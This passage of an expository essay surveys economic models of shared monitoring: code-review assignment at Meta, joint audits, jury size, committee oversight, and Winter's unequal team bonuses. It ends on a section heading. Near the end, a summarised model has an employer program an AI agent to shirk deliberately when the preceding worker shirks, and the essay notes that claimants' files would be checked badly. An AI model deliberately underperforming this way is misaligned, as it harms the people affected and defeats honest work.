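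The finding about time on the page does not rule out a modest drop in attention, because Rigby and colleagues report a p-value of 0.37 but not the size of the difference or its confidence interval. They also do not separate the named reviewer's time from the rest of the team's. And a reviewer can have the page open without paying attention to it.

In another trial, run in winter 2023 with 28,000 authors, they reordered the suggested reviewers so that less busy colleagues moved up the list. The workload of the person at the top fell by about 18%, but authors chose that person for only 20% of changes, down from 30%. When the top suggestion had time but lacked expertise, authors went further down the list to a more experienced colleague. Reviews did not get faster. Authors who choose their own reviewers will therefore tend to keep giving work to the same experts. Drawing a reviewer at random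 from a shortlist should partly prevent this.

### Faster reviews and missed errors

The trial found that naming a reviewer made reviews faster, but Rigby and colleagues did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught, so we can't tell whether the reviews got better or worse. At Meta, a change has to wait until somebody reviews it, so free-riding mostly causes delays. In an office whose AI recommendations take effect unless somebody objects, free-riding would lead to wrongful stops. Naming a person should matter more there, but the trial did not test such a rule.

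Naming one person also gives up the second readings that a group with no named reader sometimes provides by accident. Suppose five caseworkers share a queue, each opens a file 33% of the time, as in Diekmann's equilibrium, and everyone who opens it reads it before the decision takes effect. If each reader independently catches 90% of errors, the group misses 17% of errors and a single named reader misses 10%. If each catches only 50%, the group misses 40% and the named reader 50%. The two arrangements do equally well when a reader catches about 77% of errors, so naming one person is better only if readers catch more than that.

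The comparison also depends on how many people volunteer. In Franzen's groups of five, 43% did. At that rate, if each reader catches 90% of errors, the unnamed group would miss 9%, slightly less than the 10% a single named reader would miss. But the group would average more than two readings per file, and two named reviewers would miss only 1% if both read as carefully as they would alone. Naming two reviewers ensures that both open the file, but it doesn't reduce their temptation to skim when a colleague is checking the same thing.

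The trial also took place before AI systems wrote much of the code that reaches reviewers. If AI systems produce many more changes than people used to, each extra review becomes a greater burden on a busy engineer. Naming a reviewer can settle who should do a review, but it can't make the review worthwhile for that person if the effort exceeds what they stand to gain.

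## Joint audits and other cases of several monitors over one agent

In a joint audit, two accounting firms check a company's accounts separately but at the same time and sign a single report. Denmark required joint audits from 1930 to 2005, and France still requires them for many companies.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) argued in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* that hiring a second audit firm changes what the first one does, because each firm can save money by gathering less evidence and relying on the other's work. They were objecting to the usual argument for joint audits, which is that a second set of evidence can't do harm because the auditors can ignore it if it is worthless.

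### Two firms and one opinion

In the model, each firm decides how precise its evidence will be, meaning how closely repeated estimates would agree. If two firms independently estimate the same figure, such as the value of a property the company owns, their precisions add up. More precise evidence costs more to gather. If the accounts turn out to be wrong, the two firms share the losses from lawsuits and damaged reputation. A big firm can improve its precision more cheaply than a small one, and it bears a larger share of the loss.

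Deng and colleagues found that two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm alone, for a lower fee. A big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence than the big firm would alone. This mixed pair also charges less than the big firm alone if the small firm is nearly as efficient and the big firm bears most of the loss. The European Commission proposed mixed pairs in 2010 as a way for smaller firms to win work from the four that dominate the market.

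A simplified version of the model, with an invented cost curve, gives the same results. Suppose that firm *i* pays *cᵢhᵢ*²/2 for precision *hᵢ* and bears a share *sᵢ* of the loss, and that the shares add up to 1. Let *H* be the total precision, and let *m*(*H*) be the amount by which a little more precision reduces the expected loss. This saving shrinks as *H* grows. Each firm stops where its marginal cost equals its share of the saving:

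*cᵢhᵢ* = *sᵢ* · *m*(*H*).

Dividing by *cᵢ* and adding the two firms together gives

*H* = *m*(*H*) · (*s₁*/*c₁* + *s₂*/*c₂*).

The larger the sum in brackets, the more precise the evidence. The sum is 1/*c*, where *c* is a big firm's cost, both for one big firm working alone and for two that each bear half the loss. With two firms, each does half the work because its stake has halved, as in the *k* = 2 case of Holmström's partnership. The fee is lower with two firms because the last units of precision are the most expensive, and neither firm has to produce as many as a firm working alone.

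In a mixed pair, part of the liability moves to the small firm, which finds evidence more expensive, so the big firm cuts back by more than the small firm adds. If evidence costs the small firm twice as much and it bears 40% of the loss, the sum in brackets drops by 20%. If the expected loss is also inversely proportional to precision, total precision falls by about 7%. In this version, the cost difference alone causes the decline, which is smaller when the big firm bears more of the loss.

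The result reverses if the firms' losses add up to more than a single auditor's loss, as can happen when a scandal damages each firm's reputation regardless of who else signed. If both firms in the example bore the full loss, total precision would be about 14% higher than with the big firm alone. The result also reverses if the cost of precision rises steeply enough. With a cost proportional to the cube of precision, the same mixed pair, sharing the loss 60–40, would gather more precise evidence than the big firm alone. The comparison also depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired, since adding a big firm to a small one always raises precision in this version.

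### What happened in Denmark

When the Danish requirement ended, most companies went back to one auditor. By 2009, only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one, according to figures that Deng and colleagues cite. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied listed Danish companies outside the financial sector from 2002 to 2010. It found that joint audits cost more, and it found no link between joint audits and audit quality.

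They measured audit quality by abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a year's profit that comes from accounting entries instead of cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. They are abnormal when the company's ordinary business doesn't explain them, which may mean managers inflated the profit and the auditors let them.

Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021) reported in *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry, that most other studies also found no effect on audit quality. Most of the Danish finance directors Holm and Thinggaard surveyed thought that a Big Four firm did as good an audit alone as in a pair. Holm and Thinggaard also analysed accruals in the year of the change to a single auditor and the two years after it, and found no difference.

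A Swedish study found higher quality under joint audits, but Swedish companies choose them voluntarily. A company that is confident in its accounts may hire two auditors to show it, so the second auditor may not be the cause of the higher quality. An Egyptian study with a similar finding covered only 32 companies.

The Danish comparison may also be a weak test of joint audits. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (Jemaa, Jeppesen and M'hirsi, 2023) traces their history in France and Denmark. Large audit networks began trying to get around the rule in the 1980s. The French auditors' association responded with further rules that closed the gaps. Danish local firms only argued against the networks, and the joint audit had eroded well before its abolition. If one of the two Danish auditors was already doing little by 2004, dropping that auditor could hardly have changed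 the quality of the work.

### Fees, pairs and weak measures

The prediction about fees had the least support. André and Schatt, in *Joint audits*, report that audits cost more in France than in Britain or Italy after allowing for many other factors. Based on the strength of the three legal systems, they had expected audits to cost less in France. They attribute the difference to joint audits, although a comparison of three countries can't rule out other national differences. Dijkgraaf and colleagues found several studies showing higher fees for joint audits and some showing no difference, and the academic experts they consulted knew of no evidence that joint audits lower fees.

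Deng and colleagues had allowed for this. Their prediction leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could outweigh the savings. Dijkgraaf and colleagues add that because both firms sign the report, each may charge for the risk that the other makes a mistake. If so, the firms are not simply dividing one auditor's liability, and the case for expecting less precise evidence is weaker.

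Studies that compare different kinds of auditor pairs have produced mixed evidence on the model's main claim. Two found the best quality when both auditors were among the big four, as Deng and colleagues would expect, but two others found that mixed pairs did better. Marmousez, in one of the latter, suggests that two big firms with similar methods and reputations rely on each other's work. Haak and colleagues found lower quality when the firms split the work more evenly, and suggested free-riding and poor communication as reasons. All of these studies compare joint audits with each other, so they can't show whether any pair does better than a single auditor.

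None of the archival studies observes how much evidence the auditors gathered. Abnormal accruals depend on the company's managers and business as well as its auditors, and Dijkgraaf and colleagues say every such indicator only partly approximates quality. A 7% loss in precision, or a gain, could easily go unnoticed in such data. An earlier review, *Joint Audit* by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, likewise found only limited support for the claim that joint audits raise quality. The studies therefore suggest that joint audits don't bring large benefits, but they can't show whether free-riding does any harm.

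In an experiment, Hoos and colleagues asked senior auditors and partners at a big Dutch firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some believed that a second firm shared the audit, some that a colleague in their own firm would review their judgment, and some that nobody would. Those who expected an internal review were significantly more skeptical than the others, and those in the joint audit were the least skeptical. The three groups considered the same number of facts and took about the same time, so any slackening was in how critically they judged the facts. Hoos and colleagues suggest that sharing the responsibility made the consequences of a mistake seem smaller. However, the participants faced no real lawsuit, and fear of a lawsuit drives effort in the model.

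### How France divides the work

Dijkgraaf and colleagues (2021) describe French rules that require two auditors for every entity that must publish consolidated accounts, which cover a whole group of companies. Banks, finance companies and investment firms need two auditors whether or not they publish such accounts. Each auditor independently assesses the risk of errors. The two then plan the audit together, divide up the detailed checks and review each other's work.

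The regulator also monitors how evenly the firms split hours and fees. It presumes that a split of up to 60–40 is balanced. Beyond 70–30, it presumes the split is unbalanced and expects the firms to justify it. It always treats 90–10 as disproportionate. The aim is to prevent one firm from doing all the work while the other only signs.

Deng and colleagues modelled a different arrangement, in which both firms gather evidence about the same figure. French auditors mostly check different figures, and an undetected error in either part makes the joint report wrong. The main risk is therefore that the weaker firm does its part badly, though each could still free-ride when reviewing the other's work. Dividing the checks also reduces the cost of duplication, and the regulator told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that the extra cost was minor.

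The regulator defends the system mainly by arguing that managers find it harder to collude with two auditors than with one, and that two firms can stand up to a client more easily. The French parliament had the same aim when it made joint audits compulsory in 1966. This defence has little to do with precision, and Deng and colleagues' model leaves out collusion, so a joint audit could gather less evidence and still protect investors better. The regulator points to France's relatively few accounting scandals, but it hasn't tested the effect of joint audits on audit quality.

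### Financiers who can't see each other's monitoring

Auditors watch a company on behalf of others. Investors may also watch it for themselves, and their payoffs then depend on one another. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2004), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, model two financiers who each put up half the money for a project. Only the entrepreneur sees the profit and can hide part of it. Each financier chooses an amount of monitoring *p* between 0 and 1, for example by hiring lawyers or accountants, and the share of the profit that the entrepreneur can't hide is

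*q* = *p₁* + *p₂* − *p₁p₂*.

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent reviewers catches an error. The financiers split whatever profit the monitoring exposes. Each also offers the entrepreneur a choice between a larger payment with light monitoring and a smaller payment with heavier monitoring. An entrepreneur with a high profit has more to lose from monitoring and so chooses the larger payment.

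If the financiers act as one, they monitor until any more would cost more than it brings in. If neither can see what the other does, each bears the full cost of its own monitoring but gets only half of the profit it exposes, so each monitors less than it would if both could commit to matching each other. Above a certain profit, neither monitors, and both accept a fixed payment, like interest on a loan.

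In the model, if the financiers try to remedy this by verifying each other's monitoring, or by hiring one monitor and sharing the bill, they end up with more monitoring than they would want if they acted as one. Each pays only half the cost of extra monitoring. Each also gains by steering the entrepreneur towards heavier monitoring, because the other financier then receives a smaller direct payment.

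In the paper's numerical example, financiers who act as one choose *p* = 1/3 each, so the share of profit that the entrepreneur can't hide is 56%. With a shared monitor but separate contracts, the share is 75%. If the financiers monitor separately, many equilibria are possible, because each one's monitoring depends on what it expects of the other. At a profit of 0.5 in the paper's units, the share ranges from 36% to 75%, depending on the equilibrium, and in some equilibria it is below 56% at every level of profit.

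The financiers therefore have to coordinate both the monitoring and the payments. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a syndicated loan, in which several banks lend together and a lead manager stops any of them from making its own deal with the borrower.

If the two financiers' efforts were complementary, so that one's monitoring made the other's more effective, there would be even less monitoring, because an entrepreneur who accepted more from one would choose less from the other. Complementary tasks usually encourage effort, but in this model the entrepreneur chooses how much monitoring to accept from the options the financiers offer.

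In the model, monitoring is also a contest over a fixed profit. Less monitoring leaves the three parties better off in total because they waste less money on lawyers, even though the financiers are worse off. Reviewers at a benefits office prevent harm to people outside the contract, so less scrutiny from them is not a saving.

An employer can create similar free-riding among its own managers. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2016), in *Performance monitoring by managerial teams*, model several managers who measure the output of one group of workers and receive a bonus based on that measurement. The managers dislike risk, so they work to make the measurement more accurate. One manager's work makes everyone's bonus steadier, so the others do less.

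Liang and colleagues conclude that total monitoring falls as managers are added. When managers are equally able, total monitoring in their equation is proportional to the average bonus rate, so it falls if the employer divides a fixed bonus rate among more people. If each new manager gets the same rate as the first, total monitoring stays the same, as in Varian's total-effort case. A second manager can still be worth hiring if the two split the workers into separate groups, because small groups are easier to measure.

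### Committees that share what they learn

*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative committees that monitor a government agency as it carries out a project they both value. The committees see what the project cost, but only the agency knows whether the cost was high because the project was difficult or because the agency made little effort to save money. Each committee can pay for an audit that reveals the project's difficulty with probability π, and both committees learn the result of any audit.

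The leak creates the free-riding. Suppose that knowing the truth is worth 100 to each committee and that an audit always succeeds. An audit that costs 150 is worth doing, since the committees together gain 200, but neither will pay for it alone. Audits that cost less than 100 go ahead, and those that cost more than 200 aren't worth doing, so there is too little oversight only at intermediate costs. Gailmard uses this to reconcile political scientists who hold that Congress neglects oversight with those who deny it.

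Better audits can make the committees worse off. Suppose that an audit costs 20 and succeeds 72% of the time. A second audit then succeeds where the first fails in 20.2% of cases, so it is worth 20.2 to the committee that pays for it, just above its cost. Both committees audit, and they learn the truth 92% of the time. If the success rate rises to 73%, the second audit is worth only 19.7 to that committee, so one committee stops auditing. The chance of learning the truth falls to 73%, and the committees' joint gain, net of audit costs, falls from 144 to 126. A second audit would still have been worth about 39 to the two committees together.

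The problem arises even though the committees in this model want the same thing from the agency. A merged committee would avoid it by counting the full benefit of each audit. Rewards that go only to the committee that does the work, such as favorable press coverage, only partly solve the problem. If an audit that always succeeds also brings its sponsor publicity worth 30, a committee will pay up to 130 for it. But the audit is worth 230 to the committees jointly, so audits that cost between 130 and 230 still don't happen.

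Keeping the findings secret would also remove the free-riding, but each committee would then have to pay for its own audit to learn the same thing. Secrecy wouldn't work for two caseworkers who check the same file, because a wrongful stop that one of them blocks is blocked for both.

### Jurors who stop listening

Judges in the United States have argued that six-person juries are inferior to twelve-person ones. The Condorcet jury theorem supports them. If each juror is independently right more than half the time, a majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, objected that jurors on a larger jury have less reason to make the effort to follow the trial, so each knows less about the case.

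*A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) restates the model with a worked example. Each juror either listens or doesn't. Jurors who listen get the right answer 75% of the time, but listening lowers their payoff by 0.1. A correct verdict is worth 1 to every juror. Jurors who didn't listen abstain, the rest decide by majority, and a coin toss settles ties. In the table, each juror listens with the probability that makes listening and not listening equally good for them, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

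| Jurors | Chance that each one listens | Average number listening | Correct verdicts | Correct if all listened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 42% | 1.27 | 71% | 84% |
| 6 | 20% | 1.22 | 70% | 90% |
| 12 | 10% | 1.19 | 69% | 97% |

Twelve jurors do slightly worse than one. The larger loss is that they reach the correct verdict only 69% of the time, when they could reach it 97% of the time by listening. Much of the free-riding comes from majority voting. When one juror is listening, a second listener adds nothing, because the two either agree or produce a tie that a coin toss decides. A third raises the chance of a correct verdict by only 9 percentage points, which is worth less than the effort of listening. In a panel where one objection stops the decision, a second reader can catch errors that the first one missed, so readers are likely to stay more attentive.

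The exact result depends on what happens when nobody listens. The table assumes that the verdict is then a coin toss. Mukhopadhaya instead counted such a verdict as worthless, which gives jurors a stronger reason to listen. Under that assumption, three jurors do best, with about 78% of verdicts correct.

Bag and colleagues also found equilibria in which extra jurors do no harm. If everyone expects one particular juror to listen, the others ignore the trial, and the jury is right 75% of the time whatever its size. No equilibrium is best for every juror, because those who ignore the trial prefer the most accurate equilibrium, while those expected to listen would rather spread the effort. When Bag and colleagues subtracted all the jurors' effort from the value of a correct verdict, a single judge still did better than any jury in their example.

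Other work suggests that oversized committees are a smaller problem than this. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) models a committee whose members decide whether to pay for information and then make the best decision that the pooled information allows. In this model, any committee larger than the best size, however large, does better than one with two members fewer than the best size. An employer unsure of the right number therefore risks little by choosing too many, provided that the members have the same aims and pool what they know honestly.

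Jurors in Mukhopadhaya's model also can't pay partial attention. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021) lets committee members choose how much to learn. Each member learns less in a larger committee, but the committee as a whole can learn more. Its total information grows without limit as members join if and only if the first bit of learning takes almost no effort. Whether a large panel of reviewers is useful may therefore depend on how much work a reviewer has to do before noticing anything. A glance at a short summary may be enough to spot some errors, but a reviewer who has to read forty pages before the recommendation makes sense is more likely to leave the reading to someone else.

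## Winter's unequal bonuses for identical team members

A juror who expects the others to follow the trial has less reason to follow it. But when a job fails unless everyone does their part, people slack off because they doubt that the others will do theirs. Van Huyck's groups collapsed this way. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, the economist Eyal Winter (2004) found that an employer who wants to use bonuses to remove that doubt at the lowest cost may have to pay identical people different amounts for identical work.

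### One file in two parts

Suppose two caseworkers, Ana and Ben, split a benefit file. Ana checks the income records and Ben checks who lives in the household. The decision survives an appeal only if both parts are right. A carefully checked part is always right, and a skimmed part is right half the time. The decision therefore survives with probability 0.25 if both skim, 0.5 if one is careful and 1 if both are. Careful work costs each caseworker *c*, measured in money.

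The first careful caseworker adds 0.25 to the chance of success and the second adds 0.5, so the tasks are complementary. The office learns only whether the decision survived. It can promise each caseworker a bonus for success but cannot fine either for failure. It can set the two bonuses as it likes because Ana and Ben, unlike Holmström's partners, are not dividing a fixed output.

If Ben is careful, Ana's care raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so the effort is worthwhile if her bonus is at least 2*c*. If Ben skims, her care raises it only from 0.25 to 0.5, so she needs at least 4*c*.

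With bonuses of 2*c* each, careful work by both is a Nash equilibrium, but so is skimming by both. Ana and Ben both prefer the careful outcome, which leaves each of them with *c* rather than 0.5*c*. But if only Ana is careful, her average bonus just covers her effort, so she would do better to skim too. Even at 2.2*c*, she gains by being careful only if she thinks Ben is at least 82% likely to be careful.

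The office could pay Ana and Ben just over 4*c* each, so that both would be careful whatever they expected of each other. That costs about 8*c* per successful decision. Winter's scheme pays just over 4*c* to Ana and just over 2*c* to Ben, about 6*c* in total. Ana is then careful whatever she expects of Ben. Ben knows her bonus, so he expects her to be careful, and just over 2*c* is enough to make him careful too. Both being careful is then the only equilibrium.

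If the office only needs careful work to be one possible outcome, it can pay 4*c* in total. Paying another 2*c* guarantees careful work, but this is worthwhile only if Ana and Ben might not reach the better equilibrium by themselves. Winter (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Incentives and Discrimination*, shows that the smaller equal bonuses are enough if team members can coordinate their choices. The office might therefore save the extra 2*c* if Ana and Ben talk before they start work, much like the players who exchange messages in the two-person game that Devetag and Ortmann describe.

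The slides also consider giving all the tasks to one person. If Ana checks both parts, skimming both would cut her chance of a bonus from 1 to 0.25 and save her 2*c* of effort, so a bonus of 2.67*c* is enough to keep her careful. That is less than half of what the office would pay the pair, because Ana doesn't have to worry that a colleague will skim. An office whose caseworkers have time to read whole files would therefore save money by not splitting them.

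### Larger teams and tiny differences

The scheme extends to any number of members. The office puts them in an order and sets each bonus just high enough to make work worthwhile if everyone earlier in the order works and everyone later shirks. The first member then works whatever the others do, the second knows this and works too, and the same reasoning applies to each later member. With three parts to the file and the same probabilities, the bonuses are 8*c*, 4*c* and 2*c*, or 14*c* in total, compared with 24*c* if all three had to be equal.

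Winter proves that every cheapest scheme of this kind pays each member a different amount if and only if the project has increasing returns, meaning that each additional member who works raises the chance of success by more than the previous one did. When the members are identical, who gets which amount is arbitrary, but the slightest difference between them settles it. In one example, three members have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the cheapest bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004 respectively, so the member with the lowest cost gets about four times as much as the member with the highest.

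People may resent unequal bonuses, but the model leaves resentment out because its members care only about their own pay and effort. In *Treating Equals Unequally* (2010), Goerg, Kube and Zultan tested unequal rewards in the laboratory, varying both the rewards and the way team members' efforts combined. They found that unequal rewards could raise productivity by making it easier for the team to coordinate, though the effect depended strongly on how their efforts combined. They concluded that treating equals equally is neither necessary nor sufficient for high performance. Any resentment evidently did not always cancel the gain, but a laboratory is a mild test of it because participants do not have to keep working together afterwards.

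### The same scheme for two reviewers

Now suppose Ana and Ben are each assigned the whole of a file that contains an error. A caseworker who reads the file catches the error with probability 0.7, and one who doesn't read it never does. Two independent readers catch it with probability 0.91, so the second adds only 0.21. The office pays both Ana and Ben a bonus if either one finds the error.

A caseworker who reads alone needs a bonus of *c*/0.7, or about 1.4*c*, while one whose colleague also reads needs *c*/0.21, or about 4.8*c*. The table compares these figures with those for the split file.

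| | Split file | Two readers of the same file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if nobody works | 0.25 | 0 |
| If one works | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| If both work | 1 | 0.91 |
| Bonus needed if the colleague shirks | 4*c* | 1.4*c* |
| Bonus needed if the colleague works | 2*c* | 4.8*c* |
| Cheapest bonuses that make both work for certain | 4*c* and 2*c* | 4.8*c* each |

In the split file, Ana's diligence made Ben's more valuable, so the office could pay him less by paying her more, but here her diligence makes his less valuable. Each of them needs a bonus of 4.8*c* to read the file when they know the other will read it. If both bonuses are just above 4.8*c*, reading is the best choice for each whatever the other does, so there is no bad equilibrium to remove and the office gains nothing by paying them unequally. This agrees with Winter's general condition, under which equal bonuses are enough whenever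 the last member to work adds the least.

Unequal bonuses are still useful if the office wants only one careful reader. With equal bonuses between 1.4*c* and 4.8*c*, each caseworker wants to read only if the other does not, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Paying Ana 1.5*c* and Ben nothing settles who reads, just as putting Ana's name on the file would.

To get both to read, the office pays 9.5*c* in 91% of cases, or about 8.7*c* on average, compared with an average of *c* for a lone reader. The extra 7.7*c* raises the catch rate by 0.21, so it is justified only if catching an error is worth more than about 36*c*. But Ben's effort itself would be worthwhile if catching an error were worth more than 4.8*c*. If the office could tell who caught each error, it could pay each reader just over 1.4*c* for every error they found, at an average cost of about 2*c* for the pair, and the gap between the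 two thresholds would almost disappear.

These sums are correct only if every file contains an error. If one file in ten does, all the bonuses must be ten times as large, because the caseworkers have to read the other nine files too.

### Which reviews need everyone's effort

Two reviewers' checks are substitutes if one careful reviewer, with no effort from the other, still achieves most of what the pair would achieve together. This is the case when two people read the same file or two audit firms value the same property. Tasks at successive stages are complements. If one person collects a claimant's records and another judges what they show, careful judgment achieves little when the records are the wrong ones.

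The same panel's checks can be substitutes or complements, depending on what caseworkers do with files they have not read. Suppose both caseworkers must confirm a stop before it takes effect. If those who do not read a file confirm it anyway, one careful reader can block a wrongful stop, so the checks are substitutes. If they leave it unsigned, a justified stop goes through only when both do their work, so the checks are complements. An office could therefore use Winter's unequal bonuses if its main worry was the backlog of unsigned files, but not if it was worried about wrongful stops.

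Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, argues that employers should prefer teams whose members handle different stages of one product to teams whose members do the same job on different products, because complementary work makes incentives cheaper. A review office that followed this advice would split its files. Keeping people working costs 6*c* with the split file above and 9.5*c* with two full readings, but the split-file example assumed that careful caseworkers never make mistakes. If a careful reader misses three errors in ten, a split file lets through 30% of errors and a double reading only 9%, because the second reader catches most of what the first missed.

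### Seeing what the last person did

Ana and Ben chose their effort without seeing each other's. Suppose instead that Ben starts after Ana has finished and can see how carefully she checked the income records. If she skimmed them and his bonus is 2*c*, he would net nothing on average by working carefully and 0.5*c* by skimming. He therefore makes the same choice she did.

Ana now has more to lose by skimming, because Ben will then skim too and the chance of success will fall from 1 to 0.25 instead of to 0.5. A bonus of 1.33*c* is enough to keep her careful, so the two bonuses total 3.33*c*, compared with 6*c* under the earlier unequal bonuses. In Winter's analysis, if both bonuses are raised very slightly, careful work by both is also the only equilibrium in which Ben does what is best for him whatever Ana chooses. Nobody has to report or confront Ana, because she expects Ben to skim in his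 own interest if she does.

In larger teams, members need not watch everybody. If each sees only the person immediately before, a lapse by the first leads the second to lapse, and so on down the line. Winter proves that this chain is the cheapest arrangement and that the most expensive is one where nobody sees anyone else's work. With three caseworkers and the same probabilities, the chain's bonuses are 1.14*c*, 1.33*c* and 2*c*, a total of 4.48*c*. If nobody could see the others' work, the office would need 6*c* even to make careful work by all three a possible equilibrium. The last person earns most because nobody comes after them to react.

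Published evidence fits the theory loosely. Winter cites a 2002 study by Teasley and colleagues, who found that software teams sharing a "war room" were twice as productive as similar teams in ordinary offices. But people in one room can also ask each other questions, which might explain the whole difference. Winter's more specific study of baseball, with Eric Gould, found that players with complementary roles tended to try harder when their teammates did, while players who could substitute for each other tended to try less hard. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010), the article that grew out of the working paper, likewise concludes that visibility helps less when team members can substitute for each other.

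Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, explain why. If two caseworkers are assigned the same file and Ben sees that Ana has not opened it, his reading is worth 0.7 instead of 0.21. This gives him more reason to read it, so Ana need not fear that he will skip the file too. With the bonuses of 4.8*c*, letting Ben watch Ana saves the office no money. With smaller bonuses, Ana can leave the file to him.

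Their paper also covers how closely an employer should inspect people who can sometimes see each other work. If their tasks are complementary, the employer can inspect less as colleagues see more, even though the colleagues tell the employer nothing. The inspections should concentrate on the people at the end of the sequence, whose lapses set off the fewest others. If their efforts are substitutes, the employer should inspect just as much whether or not colleagues can see each other. An office with two readers per file, whose efforts are substitutes, therefore could not reread fewer sampled files just because the readers sit together.

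*Peer Transparency in Teams* (Bag and Pepito, 2012) models two people with complementary tasks who add effort over two rounds. If they can't see each other's first-round effort, they can end up in a worse equilibrium, which seeing it removes. In cases where they cooperate fully only if they can see this effort, neither person puts in all their effort at once.

### Bonuses that colleagues cannot see

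Winter's unequal scheme works because Ben knows about Ana's larger bonus. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) found that if the employer keeps bonuses private, the cheapest scheme pays identical people the same.

In a simple version, a coin toss decides whether Ana's bonus is 4*c* or 2*c*, and Ben knows about the toss but not the result. If Ana gets 4*c*, she will be careful whatever Ben does. Ben therefore knows she is at least 50% likely to be careful, so he needs only 2.67*c* to be careful himself. Because Ben will be careful, 2*c* is enough for Ana to be careful too. The average total is 5.67*c*, less than 6*c*.

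The office can pay even less if both caseworkers are unsure who ranks first. Suppose it secretly draws a starting number from 1 to 10, then randomly gives that number to one caseworker and the next number to the other. A caseworker with number 1 knows that the other has 2, and gets 4*c*. One with number 11 knows that the other has 10, and gets 2*c*. Anybody else thinks the colleague's number is equally likely to be one lower or one higher, and gets 2.67*c*. The holder of 1 will work, which makes working worthwhile for a holder of 2, then for a holder of 3, and so on up to 11. The average total is 5.4*c*. As the range of numbers grows, almost everyone gets 2.67*c* and the average total approaches 5.33*c*.

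Uncertainty saves money because added confidence in a teammate reduces the required bonus most for the person with the least confidence. Under Winter's scheme, Ben is certain that Ana will work, but Ana has no assurance that Ben will. Making Ana more confident and Ben less so lowers the bonus Ana needs by more than it raises the bonus Ben needs.

Halac and colleagues therefore conclude that the cheapest scheme discriminates between identical workers only if the employer must make bonuses public. They suggest that pay transparency rules may be counterproductive as a remedy for discrimination, or else that firms discriminate for reasons other than incentives. The advantage of secret bonuses disappears if workers can prove their bonuses to each other. It also depends on workers following a long chain of reasoning. A caseworker with number 9 has to trust that a colleague with 8 would trust a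 colleague with 7, and so on down to 1. The saving in this example is at most 11%, which is small for a scheme that relies on such reasoning.

### An AI in the middle of the chain

If people on a team work because their colleagues watch them, replacing one of them with a machine may weaken the others' incentive to work. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, study this in Winter's chain, where each person sees whether the one before worked, and shirks if that person shirked. The employer can put an AI agent in one position. It does the task as well as a person would, at the same cost *c*, and always works, even if the person before it shirked.

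That reliability can weaken the incentives of people who work before the AI. Suppose three caseworkers check successive parts of a file and an AI replaces the middle one. If the first caseworker skims, the AI works anyway, and the last caseworker sees nothing amiss and works too. Skimming then lowers the chance of success only to 0.5, whereas with three humans it would fall to 0.125, so the first caseworker's bonus must rise from 1.14*c* to 2*c*. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example, counting each bonus only for the share of files on which that person works.

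| Arrangement | First | Middle | Last | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1.14*c* | 1.33*c* | 2*c* | 4.48*c* |
| AI always replaces the middle person | 2*c* | AI | 2*c* | 5*c* |
| AI always replaces the last person | 1.33*c* | 2*c* | AI | 4.33*c* |
| AI replaces the first person on 45% of files and the last on 55% | 1.33*c* | 1.63*c* | 2*c* | 4.27*c* |

Replacing the middle person with the AI saves 1.33*c* in bonuses, but the AI costs *c* and the first person's bonus rises by 0.86*c*. The change would save money only if the AI cost less than about half as much as the caseworker's effort.

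Cheng and colleagues prove that, in teams of three, the employer should never replace the middle person with AI, and should be at least as likely to replace the last person as the first. They also find that the employer should not replace anyone with certainty. Shifting the AI from the first position towards the last saves more in bonuses at a steady rate, but raises the middle person's bonus at an increasing rate, so varying the AI's position is better than always replacing the first person or always replacing the last. In practice, an office could assign the AI to different positions on different files. People must not be able to tell the AI's work from a colleague's, because the advantage of varying its position disappears if they can.

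After the AI arrives, the first two people's bonuses rise because a lapse by either now does less damage, while the last person's bonus stays the same. This narrows the gap between the highest and lowest bonuses. The middle person gains, but the last person ends up worse off even with the same bonus, because the AI takes some of their files.

The employer may also do best to leave the AI idle some of the time. If the AI is always working on some part of the job, everyone knows that at least one part will be done. When one finished part is much better than none, this makes shirking seem less harmful, so the employer has to offer larger bonuses to compensate.

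In a further version, the employer can program the AI to shirk when the person before it shirks. Using the AI then doesn't weaken the deterrent against shirking, so the employer should always replace the last person, who is the most expensive. In the example, the total falls to 3.48*c*. In a benefits office, though, the AI would deliberately check a claimant's file badly because a caseworker had skimmed it. An AI that could detect skimming could also report it, and the office could then pay for careful work directly. The model excludes this because the employer sees only whether the project succeeded.

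Cheng and colleagues offer no data on whether chains of workers behave like this, and they require only that careful work by everyone be one equilibrium, not the only one. They cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which adding AI to teams interfered with coordination and reduced individual effort. That result is consistent with their argument, but a new teammate may disrupt a team's coordination for many other reasons.

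An AI that reads the same file as a caseworker weakens the caseworker's incentive in a different way, because substitute checks have no chain of deterrence to interrupt. If the AI catches 95% of errors, a caseworker who independently catches 70% raises the total by only 3.5 percentage points. A reward for the joint result would have to be nearly 29*c* to make checking worthwhile, six times the reward needed with a human colleague who catches 70%. If the office instead pays the caseworker for every error they personally find, including those the AI also found, 1.4*c* is still enough, provided they give their verdict before seeing the AI's.

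## Control rooms and hospital wards: what a second checker changed

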